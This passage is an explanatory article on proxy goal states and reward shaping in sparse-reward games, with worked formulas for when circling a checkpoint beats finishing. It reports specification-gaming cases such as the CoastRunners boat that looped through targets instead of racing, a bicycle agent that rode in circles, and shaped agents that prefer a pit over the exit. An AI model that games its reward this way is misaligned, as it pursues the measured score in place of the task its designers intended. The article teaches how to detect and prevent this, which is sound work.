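# Proxy goal states in sparse-reward games and how they diverge from success

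## Sparse rewards, success conditions and the goal states used in their place

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical scores, called rewards, for the results. Games are a common testing ground because a computer can play them millions of times and the rules determine whether the player won. Many games give a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never get that far. Designers therefore often reward the agent for reaching a proxy goal state, which is easier to reach, such as a checkpoint on a race track, an item the player will need later, or a screen that resembles the last screen of a winning run. Agents trained this way sometimes learn the whole task, but sometimes they only become very good at reaching the proxy.

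### The basic terms in a small game

In an example game with two rooms, the player starts in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. The door leads to a second room with a green exit square. To win, the player must take the key, open the door and step on the exit. *Door Key*, a grid puzzle that the Farama Foundation maintains for testing learning agents, is nearly the same game.

The state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what can happen next, here the player's position and direction, whether the player holds the key, and whether the door is open. The actions are the available moves, here turning left or right, stepping forward, picking up and opening. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by assigning a probability to each action. An episode is one play of the game, which ends when the player reaches the exit or time runs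 out. The reward is 1 for stepping on the exit and 0 for everything else.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount per step. With γ = 0.99, a player who reaches the exit on step 20 earns a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Reaching it on step 100 earns about 0.37, and never reaching it earns 0. *Door Key* also favors speed, but through the reward itself, which is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed) for a win and 0 for a failure. A win in a tenth of the allowed steps earns 0.91, and a win on the last allowed step earns 0.1.

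### Why sparse rewards stall learning

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes an environment as having sparse rewards if a player who picks each action with equal probability has almost no chance of earning one. This is usually because the reward is far from the start, but a nearby reward can be just as hard to find if it exists for only a few moments.

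Learning algorithms make an action more likely when it led to a higher return than the alternatives did. If every episode so far has returned zero, the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another. It keeps acting at random, which has so far failed to find the reward.

The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game that researchers run in its Atari 2600 version. According to the description in Farama Foundation's *MontezumaRevenge*, the player must get the emperor's treasure out of a maze of chambers. The first level has 24 rooms. The first reward is a key in the opening room, and *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to reach it: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left and jump over an enemy, then climb a third ladder. Walking off one of the platforms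 is fatal, and so is touching the enemy, a skull. The player then has to take the key back almost to the start, to the two doors it opens. In the usual set-up, an agent chooses among 18 actions every four frames.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product:

p(first key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(over skull) × p(up ladder 3)

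The probabilities multiply, so the chance of completing every stage is far smaller than the chance of completing any one. If each of the five stages went right one time in ten (an invented figure), all five would go right one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen say that uniformly random play earns about one reward per half million steps. They do not describe a measurement, so this figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

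A toy problem in the same paper shows how quickly this gets worse. An agent walks along a cliff of N states. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. Only the last state gives a reward. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to earn its first reward, which is about a thousand steps for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and a billion for N = 30.

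Early deep learning agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, the deep Q-network known for its results on other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, another standard algorithm, also scored 0 after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, and that the actions it had learned tended to kill the player almost at once.

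These zeros are lower than the half-million estimate would suggest for a purely random player, which would make 50 million choices in 200 million frames, at one every four frames, and should reach the key about a hundred times. DQN probably reaches it less often, because it soon starts to take mostly the actions that its current estimates favour and acts at random on only a small share of steps. It also has to learn from any success it has. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, separates finding a rewarded sequence of actions from remembering it and adapting it to slightly different situations. The results suggested that finding the sequence was the harder part in this game, since an agent that began its episodes partway through a recorded human game reached 74,500 points.

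Agents can now make progress in the game without such help. In 2018, OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* reported the first agent to beat the average human score, which it did using a curiosity bonus. By 2023, general-purpose methods scored about 11,000 points, according to Catacora Ocana and colleagues. That is roughly enough to complete the first level, while the human record is 1.3 million.

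The task in Montezuma's Revenge is to bring out the treasure, so the points for the key are themselves an intermediate reward, put there by the game's makers. They do not get a learner very far. According to Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, ordinary algorithms usually fail to leave the first room and score 400 or lower. With an extra reward for carrying out written instructions, the agent in *Natural Language* consistently left the first room and averaged 400 points, at which stage the instructions ran out.

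### Four ways a proxy can relate to success

The success condition picks out a set of states, the success set W. It rarely contains just one. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, count an episode as a success once the state s lies within a chosen distance δ of the goal g:

r(s, g) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

In the two-room game, W contains every state in which the player stands on the exit, facing any direction and with any amount of time left. When success depends on the path, as in a three-lap race, the state must include a record of that path, such as a lap counter.

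The proxy defines its own set of states, P. An episode reaches a set if it includes at least one state from that set. The proxy is necessary if no episode can win without reaching P, and sufficient if every episode that reaches P also wins. A proxy can therefore be necessary, sufficient, both or neither.

A proxy goal can be identical to the success condition. For example, a designer could reward the agent whenever the player's coordinates match those of the exit square. This rewards exactly the winning states, so the proxy return, computed from the training reward, always equals the true return, computed from the intended reward. But the proxy is also exactly as sparse as the success condition, so a designer who wants an easier target has to choose a proxy that doesn't match it exactly.

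Holding the key is necessary for winning but not sufficient, because a player can take the key and never open the door. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for taking the key and nothing for exiting, the true reward is 1 for exiting, and γ is 0.99. Two players take the key on step 10. One then wanders until time runs out, and the other exits on step 30. Both earn a proxy return of 0.99⁹, about 0.91, but the true return is 0 for the first and about 0.75 for the second. Training on the proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer winning, because once it has the key, its expected return is the same whatever it does, as it was in Montezuma's Revenge.

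Rewarding the agent for both the key and the exit restores its preference for reaching the exit, provided it is rewarded for the key only once. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent circled through bonus targets that kept reappearing and never finished the race. Designers add the key reward because it also shortens the search. If winning takes 20 correct choices, each between two actions, random play succeeds about once in a million tries. With a reward after the tenth choice, the agent faces two searches of about a thousand tries each.

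A goal state can be sufficient for success without being necessary. Suppose a designer saves the last frame of one winning run and rewards only an exact match. The frame shows the player on the exit, facing north, with 23 seconds on the clock. Anyone who produces it has won, though a player who wins a second earlier, or facing east, gets nothing. This proxy never rewards a failure, but it is even sparser than the reward it was meant to improve on. Salimans and Chen found that their agent generally couldn't reach the exact states that came later in the recorded game, partly because of randomness in its actions and partly because it played at a different frame rate from the recording. A usable detector has to accept near matches, which may include states where the player hasn't won.

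Reaching a proxy goal state may **neither** guarantee success nor be required for it. Suppose the detector accepts any screen that looks broadly like the saved frame. The first room has the same walls as the second and a green rug where the second has its exit, so a player standing on the rug triggers the reward, a false positive, without having touched the key. The torch in the exit room also flickers, so a player who leaves while it is dark wins without triggering the reward.

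### Two measures

Two rates measure how far a proxy diverges from success. The reach rate is the share of all episodes that reach the proxy, and the conversion rate is the share of proxy-reaching episodes that also succeed.

In 100 invented episodes of the two-room game, the player picks up the key in 80 and goes on to win in 20. One of the wins happens to reproduce the saved frame exactly. The look-alike detector fires in 40 episodes, including 12 wins. It misses the other 8 wins, in which the player left in the dark and never stepped on the rug.

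| Proxy | Episodes that reach it | Wins among them | Reach rate | Conversion rate | Wins it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on the exit | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| Holding the key | 80 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| One exact winning frame | 1 | 1 | 1% | 100% | 19 |
| A screen that looks like the exit | 40 | 12 | 40% | 30% | 8 |

The overall success rate is the reach rate times the conversion rate, plus the share of episodes won without reaching the proxy. For the look-alike screen, this is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.20. The exact frame shows that a proxy can have a conversion rate of 100% and still not be a good one.

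The measures are most useful when tracked during training. Suppose that after another week of rewards for the key, 96 players in 100 pick it up and 12 leave by the exit. The reach rate has risen from 80% to 96%, and a chart of the training reward would show steady progress. But the conversion rate has halved to 12.5%, and the agent wins less often than before. The designer can see this only if play continues after the key is picked up. If training episodes end there, the conversion rate must be measured in separate test games.

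### Three faults behind the same failure

A low conversion rate does not reveal its cause. There are three faults to tell apart, and they call for different repairs.

The designer may reward the wrong state. Suppose the designer rewards "holding the key", the program detects the key correctly, and the agent learns to hold it. Only the choice of target is wrong, so the designer has to change it, for instance by adding a reward for the exit.

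The detector may misidentify the state. In this case, the designer correctly chose the exit as the target, but the program gave the reward for the green rug. Because the detector accepted the wrong set of states, a new target would not help if the same detector had to recognise it.

The agent may also learn a different goal from a correct reward, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. Suppose the agent is rewarded for reaching the exit, the detector never errs, and the exit is in the right-hand corner of every training level. "Go to the exit" and "go to the right-hand corner" then earn identical returns. In a new level with the exit on the left, the agent may take the key, open the door and walk competently to the empty corner. Varying the exit's location during training would have made the two goals earn different returns, whereas a new target or a better detector would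 not have changed any of the training rewards.

A designer can often tell the three apart by replaying a failed episode with the reward displayed. If the agent is rewarded at the key, as written, that suggests a problem with the target. If it receives an unintended reward on the rug, that suggests a problem with the detector. If it heads for the corner and receives no reward, the designer can next check what the training levels had in common.

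## Rewards that can be collected repeatedly at an intermediate state

If a game gives a checkpoint reward on every visit, the agent can either go on to the finish or keep leaving and re-entering the checkpoint to collect the reward again. Training pushes the agent towards whichever behaviour has the higher return, and a designer can often work out in advance which one that will be.

### When circling earns more than finishing

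Suppose a checkpoint pays c on every visit, and an agent that has just collected it can leave and be back in k steps. The finish is n steps away, pays R and ends the episode. There is no time limit. A reward t steps in the future is worth γᵗ times its size, so an agent that circles for ever can expect

cγᵏ + cγ²ᵏ + cγ³ᵏ + … = cγᵏ ÷ (1 − γᵏ)

An agent that heads straight for the finish can expect γⁿR. (The earlier formula for the return discounts every reward by one step less, which changes both amounts by the same factor.) Circling therefore wins when

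cγᵏ ÷ (1 − γᵏ) > γⁿR

or, rearranged, when c/R > γⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − γᵏ).

Suppose an agent at a checkpoint can either reach the finish in 100 steps for a reward R, or circle back to the checkpoint every 10 steps for a reward c each time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 0.366R and circling forever is worth 9.46c. Circling therefore gives the higher return once c exceeds about 3.9% of R.

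Comparing one lap with none gives the same threshold. An agent that does one lap before heading for the finish gains c ten steps from now, which is worth 0.904c. The lap also delays the finish by ten steps, which reduces the finish reward's discounted value of 0.366R by 9.6%, or 0.035R. The lap increases the agent's total discounted reward if c is more than 0.0387R. The agent then faces the same choice back at the checkpoint, so if one lap is worthwhile, so is the next, and the agent never leaves. With a time limit, an agent that can see the clock may do better to circle until it has just enough time left to finish.

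The threshold varies a great deal with the layout of the game and with the discount:

| Steps per lap | Steps to the finish | γ | Checkpoint value at which circling wins, as a share of the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.99 | 24% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.9% |

If a lap takes one step, the agent can stand on the checkpoint and collect continuously, so even a tiny reward is dangerous. A distant finish has a similar effect because discounting reduces its value. Changing the discount factor γ helps little. With a low γ, the finish is worth almost nothing from 100 steps away, while with a γ close to 1, the laps add up to a very large total. For a 10-step lap and a 100-step finish, the checkpoint reward above which circling is worth more than finishing peaks at 3.87% of the finish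 reward, when γ is about 0.9895, so an agent would circle for a checkpoint worth 4% of the finish whatever the value of γ.

All this assumes that the agent has accurate estimates of the value of both options. Early in training, it may never have reached the finish, so its estimate for finishing is zero and any positive c exceeds it. The agent can settle into a loop even when the designer has made R large enough, and as it repeats the loop, it less often tries actions that might lead to the finish.

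### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players score by hitting targets along the route rather than by progressing around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for agents that play racing games.

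The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded from the 20 percent gap that the agent raced a little better than people do, but its true return, counting only finished races, was zero. In the looping condition, c is the value of the three targets and k is the time they take to reappear. If the targets are the only source of points, R is at most the total value of the targets on the rest of the course, since the boat passes each of those once.

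Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to the goal. They say that shaping rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, meaning that they equal the discounted change in a number assigned to each state. This description fits a case where the designer starts with a reward for finishing and adds targets to speed up learning. In OpenAI's account, though, the game itself awarded its score for hitting targets, so the score was the original reward. Potential-based shaping would have preserved the circling, because it preserves the best policies for the original reward. The designer would first have needed to add a reward for finishing the race.

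Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The lagoon is a fair example, since a boat that could not time its laps would have found fewer targets to hit and might have scored more on the course. They note that finding a loophole counts as a good result for researchers who only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

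OpenAI suggested three other ways to set the reward or teach the behaviour. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its episodes, and very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many racing games and infer that finishing usually matters, although it might also wrongly carry over other lessons, such as that driving off the road brings only a small penalty.

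### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent can also fall into a loop without any marked checkpoint. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, it learned to ride in circles. Riding in a steady circle is also physically stable, so the bicycle was less likely to fall.

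Later accounts disagree about whether the circles went around the starting point or around the goal. They cannot have been centred exactly on the goal, because the distance to it would never have changed and the agent would have earned nothing for progress. On any other circle, the bicycle gets closer to the goal for part of each lap and farther away for the rest. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each lap brings the bicycle 20 metres closer before taking it back, and the agent earns one point per metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost. Riding to the goal earns 1,000 points for progress, but fifty laps earn the same, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

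The obvious fix is to subtract a point for every metre lost, so that the rewards over each lap add up to zero. With discounting, the total is still slightly off zero, because a loss ten steps after an equal gain counts for about 10% less at γ = 0.99. Potential-based shaping corrects for this by including the discount factor in the reward itself.

### Ways to stop the loop

A checkpoint at a fixed place in a game is easier to handle than a continuous measure of progress, because the program can reward it only once per episode. But the agent's state must then include whether it has already collected the reward. Suppose the agent sees only its position, the checkpoint gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0 after that, and the agent steps on it twice in an average episode. The agent learns that stepping there is worth about 0.5, which is too low for the first visit and too high for the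 second. After collecting the reward, the agent may turn back for another that doesn't exist, particularly if the finish is far enough away to be worth less than 0.5.

If the state records whether the agent has collected each checkpoint's reward, the agent can learn different values for a checkpoint before and after collection. Ten checkpoints that the agent can visit in any order require 1,024 combinations of these records. If each checkpoint gives its reward only after the previous one has, a counter from 0 to 10 is enough. Some games already show this record on the screen, for example by removing collected items.

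The designer also has to decide exactly which event triggers the reward. In the two-room game, the player normally takes the key once. If players could drop the key, and the program rewarded every pick-up, the agent could drop it and take it again every two steps. With the exit 20 steps away and γ = 0.99, repeating this would give a higher discounted return than winning once the reward for a pick-up reached 1.7% of the reward for the exit.

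Ending the episode at the checkpoint also prevents the loop, but the agent then can't practise what comes next. That is acceptable if reaching the checkpoint is a complete exercise, but it defeats the purpose if designers added the checkpoint to help the agent reach a later finish.

A larger reward for the finish can make finishing better than repeatedly collecting the checkpoint reward, but the amount required rises quickly with distance. If a checkpoint gives a reward of 1 and a lap takes 10 steps, the reward for a finish 100 steps away must exceed about 26. At 300 steps, it must exceed about 193. The agent must also find the finish before the larger reward can influence what it learns.

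A designer can also put the repeated reward at the finish. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a robot that trains in fixed-length episodes and earns more per step for standing still in the target zone than it can earn by driving. Arriving sooner leaves more steps at the higher rate, so the robot earns more by driving fast, without any separate reward for speed. The policy receives a signal that the robot has reached the final zone, where the rewards change, but it does not receive the target's location.

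Discounting weakens this arrangement over long distances. With the robot's discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value. The robot therefore learns mainly from a separate exploration reward, earned while driving, when it is far from the goal.

### When intermediate rewards help

Loops are a reason to choose intermediate rewards carefully, but omitting these rewards can increase the computation needed for learning. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) calculated how much computation intermediate rewards can save if the agent cannot collect them repeatedly. They call a rewarded state one-way if no policy can visit it more than once in an episode.

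In a maze, the agent can return to any square, so it can repeatedly collect a reward for reaching one. In Pac-Man, a food pellet is gone once the player eats it. If the state includes the remaining pellets, the player can never return to a state in which that pellet was still there. Keys work the same way if the player keeps them for the rest of the episode.

Zhai and colleagues measured the cost in rounds of value iteration, a planning method that stores a value for every state. All values start at zero. In each round, the method updates every state's value to the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state:

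V(s) ← max over actions of [reward + γV(next state)]

If only the finish gives a reward, the first round gives a positive value to the states next to it, and the second reaches the states two steps away. The agent therefore needs as many rounds as there are steps from start to finish before it can follow rising values from the start. With one-way rewards that every route must pass in the same order, the agent only has to find the next one, so the number of rounds falls to the longest gap between them. In a four-by-four grid with a shortest route of eight steps, two such rewards reduced the number of rounds from eight to three, and the agent still took the shortest route.

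The result assumes that every action has a predictable effect and that all the intermediate rewards are the same size. It also assumes that the method has access to the rules of the game and can update every state in each round. An agent that learns by playing has to find the states first, as on the cliff in the earlier toy problem, and the reduction from eight rounds to three doesn't account for that search.

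Many games offer a choice of routes. In Dota 2, a team battle game, three towers block each road to the enemy's base, and a team must destroy the towers on one road in order. Intermediate rewards can still reduce computation in such games, but an agent that always goes for the nearest one may take a longer route to the finish than an agent that had only the final reward. Intermediate rewards may therefore slow an agent down even when no loop is possible, which matters if the designer cares about speed as well as success.

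The proof for several routes covers fewer cases than its wording suggests, because it requires the ratio of the final reward to the intermediate reward to lie within a certain range. That range is empty whenever γ + γʰ is greater than 1, where h is the smallest number of steps between rewarded states. With γ = 0.99, rewarded states would have to be at least 459 steps apart for the proof to apply. Zhai and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, and report that agents succeeded under broader conditions in their experiments in small grid games.

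A small Pac-Man experiment in the same paper gives a more direct comparison. In every version, the reward was 10 for winning and -10 for losing, and the researchers varied the rewards for eating a pellet and for surviving a step. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from play, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
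|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Pellet rewards made a large difference after 1,000 episodes but very little after 2,500, so in a game this small they mainly saved training time. The survival reward hurt performance far more than the pellet reward helped. It is equivalent to a checkpoint that the agent can collect again at every step by staying alive. At γ = 0.99, endless survival has a higher return than an immediate win if the reward per step exceeds 0.1, and here it was 1. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught it anyway. Its win rate was still rising when the experiment ended, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

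Zhai and colleagues also give an example in which the agent never leaves an intermediate state that it can revisit on every step. The reward is 100 at that state and 10 at the finish, and γ is 0.9. They conclude that rewards on such states should be relatively small. Under the looping condition, any reward above 1, a tenth of the finish reward, would have been enough to keep the agent there.

### How practitioners choose rewards

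Few designers seem to do this calculation. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. To see what trial and error produces, the researchers watched 30 people design rewards for a simple game. The participants, from four US research universities, had all studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

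The game, Hungry Thirsty, has food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance on every step. Reaching the water is therefore an intermediate goal, and the agent can stay there for any number of steps. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

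Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and compared its score with that of the best policy for the plain game score. This separated errors in the reward from bad luck in training. The best policy did the task for 83% of participants' rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for the whole episode, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible. The agent receives 0.3 for every step it stays, whereas it might become thirsty on the way to the food. In the smaller of the two grids, opposite corners can be nine steps apart, and the chance of arriving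 without becoming thirsty is only about 39%. For adjacent corners three steps apart, it is about 73%, which helps explain why some rewards worked only in the easier layout.

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Noticing this problem did not always prevent it. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet a reward function by the same participant gave a reward of 0.5 for that condition, and with food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty.

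Earlier research on a version of the game without a fixed end found a better way to encourage drinking. Booth and colleagues report that the best-performing reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and between 0.5 and 1 for eating. Drinking improves a hungry agent's reward, but the reward is still slightly negative on every step, so the agent cannot build up a positive return by staying at the water.

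Although all the available algorithms in this study could learn from the game score alone, 97% of participants added intermediate rewards. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded reward scored about 138,000 over training with a common algorithm, while the one the participant submitted scored about 1,000.

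Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the settings used to test it. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Loops are one possible reason, though the experiment did not separate them from other causes. In the 10-step lap example, a checkpoint worth 2% of the finish does not cause circling at γ = 0.99 but does at 0.95 and 0.999.

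All of these results come from one game, and most of the participants were students with a one-hour limit. A professional team would have more time to notice an agent that never leaves the water, but it would also have far more than four rewards to set. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one fixed reward that measures the task and a separate, adjustable reward for training. A designer can then keep changing the checkpoint reward while judging every version by how many races the agent finishes.

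## Progress rewards and the state in which an episode ends

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which removes the bicycle-riding agent's incentive to ride in circles. This correction is safe in a game that never ends, but in one that does, it can make the agent prefer the wrong ending. The usual fix removes some of the guidance that the designer wanted to add.

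### How the rewards cancel

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to be to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the game's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

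The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. Every other potential along the way cancels in the same manner, so only the two ends of this "telescoping" sum remain:

total shaping = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero in a game that never ends. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

The 10-step lap around a checkpoint shows how this affects loops. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. An agent loses 1 when it leaves the checkpoint and gains 0.904, discounted to the time it left, when it returns ten steps later, for a net loss of 0.096. If it circles for ever, its discounted losses total exactly 1. The total is also 1 if it leaves for good, or if it stays at the checkpoint and loses 0.01 per step. Since the totals are equal,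 only the game's own reward can make one of these choices better than another.

In a review of the field in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn a reward. If the checkpoint's potential were −1, even a whole lap would gain the agent 0.096. But the agent could gain 1 by leaving for good, and circling forever would gain only the same total, spread over all the laps.

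### What the theorem guarantees

In a discounted game that never ends, a reward shaped with a fixed, bounded potential has the same optimal policies as the original reward. This holds however the game responds to the agent's actions and however badly the designer chose the potential. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the potential to height in a landscape, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

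Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the game. Jenner and colleagues found that knowing that some moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall, is generally not enough. Potential-based shaping is still the only kind of added reward that is always safe, as long as the agent might be able to choose between the next states that remain possible.

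The theorem gives no guarantee about how quickly the agent learns. For Q-learning with a separate stored value for every state and action, Bahrpeyma describes Wiewiora's 2003 proof that shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting each state's values at its potential and then training on the original reward. The potential serves as a first guess at how much the agent can still earn from a state, and the correct guess is zero once the game is over.

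### Games with more than one ending

In a game that ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that this term can therefore change the best policy.

Suppose γ is 1 and the game ends when the agent reaches the exit, which gives a reward of 1, or falls into a pit beside it, which gives 0. The designer bases the potentials on closeness to the exit and sets the exit's own potential to 0 because the game ends there, but forgets that the game also ends in the pit and leaves the pit's potential at 10. The starting state has a potential of 2.

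| Ending | Game reward | Final potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with both final potentials at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Pit | 0 | 10 | 0 + 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |

An agent that maximizes this reward will jump into the pit. Setting the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode makes the exit worth 1 more than the pit again.

Discounting does little to prevent this. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the second ending whenever γ is above about 0.1. Lengthening the route to both endings would not help either, because discounting shrinks the real reward along with the misleading potential.

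Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not fix the problem either. The return then depends on the potential of the state before the last one. If the agent enters the pit from a ledge with a potential of 10 and the exit from a doorway with a potential of 5, the pit is worth 8 and the exit only 4.

Episodes can also end because of a time limit. Suppose training stops every episode after 200 steps, γ is 1, and the square next to the exit has a potential of 10. An agent that waits on that square until time runs out keeps the 10, which is more than it would get for leaving. Grześ's rule of setting the final potential to zero therefore applies to any state in which an episode stops. The same square keeps its normal potential in episodes that continue past it. The agent may need to observe how much time is left for this to work well, since the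 square otherwise seems to carry a penalty of 10 on some visits and almost none on others.

The problem also affects games with several players. Grześ describes a two-player game in which the possible results are 10, 9 and −10. Normally, if the players' moves lead to −10, one of them can do better by choosing differently. A large enough potential on the final state that gives −10 makes it a stable outcome, in which neither player gains by switching alone.

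### What the repair costs

In games that give reward only at the goal, setting the final potentials to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) identify this drawback in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*.

In the two-room game, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the player holds the key and 0.6 once the door is open, with γ at 1. An agent that opens the door and then runs out of time earns 0.3 twice and loses 0.6 on the last step, so its total is zero, the same as if it had never moved. An algorithm that compares only the returns of whole episodes learns nothing from these rewards until the agent wins. One that updates its estimates after every step gets some early help, because the gain for the key affects those estimates before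 the loss at the end has propagated back through them. As the estimates improve, the incentive to move towards the goal fades, even if the agent has never reached it.

Cipollone and colleagues keep the pull by leaving the final potentials in place and training two learners on the same episodes. The first learner receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the original reward and produces the policy that the designer finally uses. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that a different policy chose. The second learner still converges to the best policy if the first keeps some chance of trying every action in every state.

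Cipollone and colleagues take their potentials from a simplified version of the game. A map might treat each room as a single state, so that the designer can solve it quickly and use each room's value as the potential of every square inside it. An even simpler map can guide learning on the first one. They report that the method made learning more efficient and that errors in the simplified model did limited harm.

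Using two learners protects the final policy but does not prevent wasted training time. In the earlier pit example, the first learner would keep jumping into the pit. The second would correctly learn that the pit earns no reward, but it would encounter the exit only when the first reached it by chance.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found that the final potential can be nonzero as long as the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current one does not depend on the agent's next action. They used this result to keep curiosity bonuses from changing which policy is optimal. Their method gives the agent bonuses during the episode and subtracts their total value on the last step. In *Door Key* and a cliff-walking game, this stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

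The correction at the last step has to make up for discounting, so it can be very large and may be hard to learn from. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 500 steps, the correction is about 150 times the discounted total of the bonuses. Bahrpeyma reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, such corrections did no better than exploration without bonuses. A 2025 method from the same research group kept the benefit of the bonuses. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look best.

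### Penalties for time and rewards for survival

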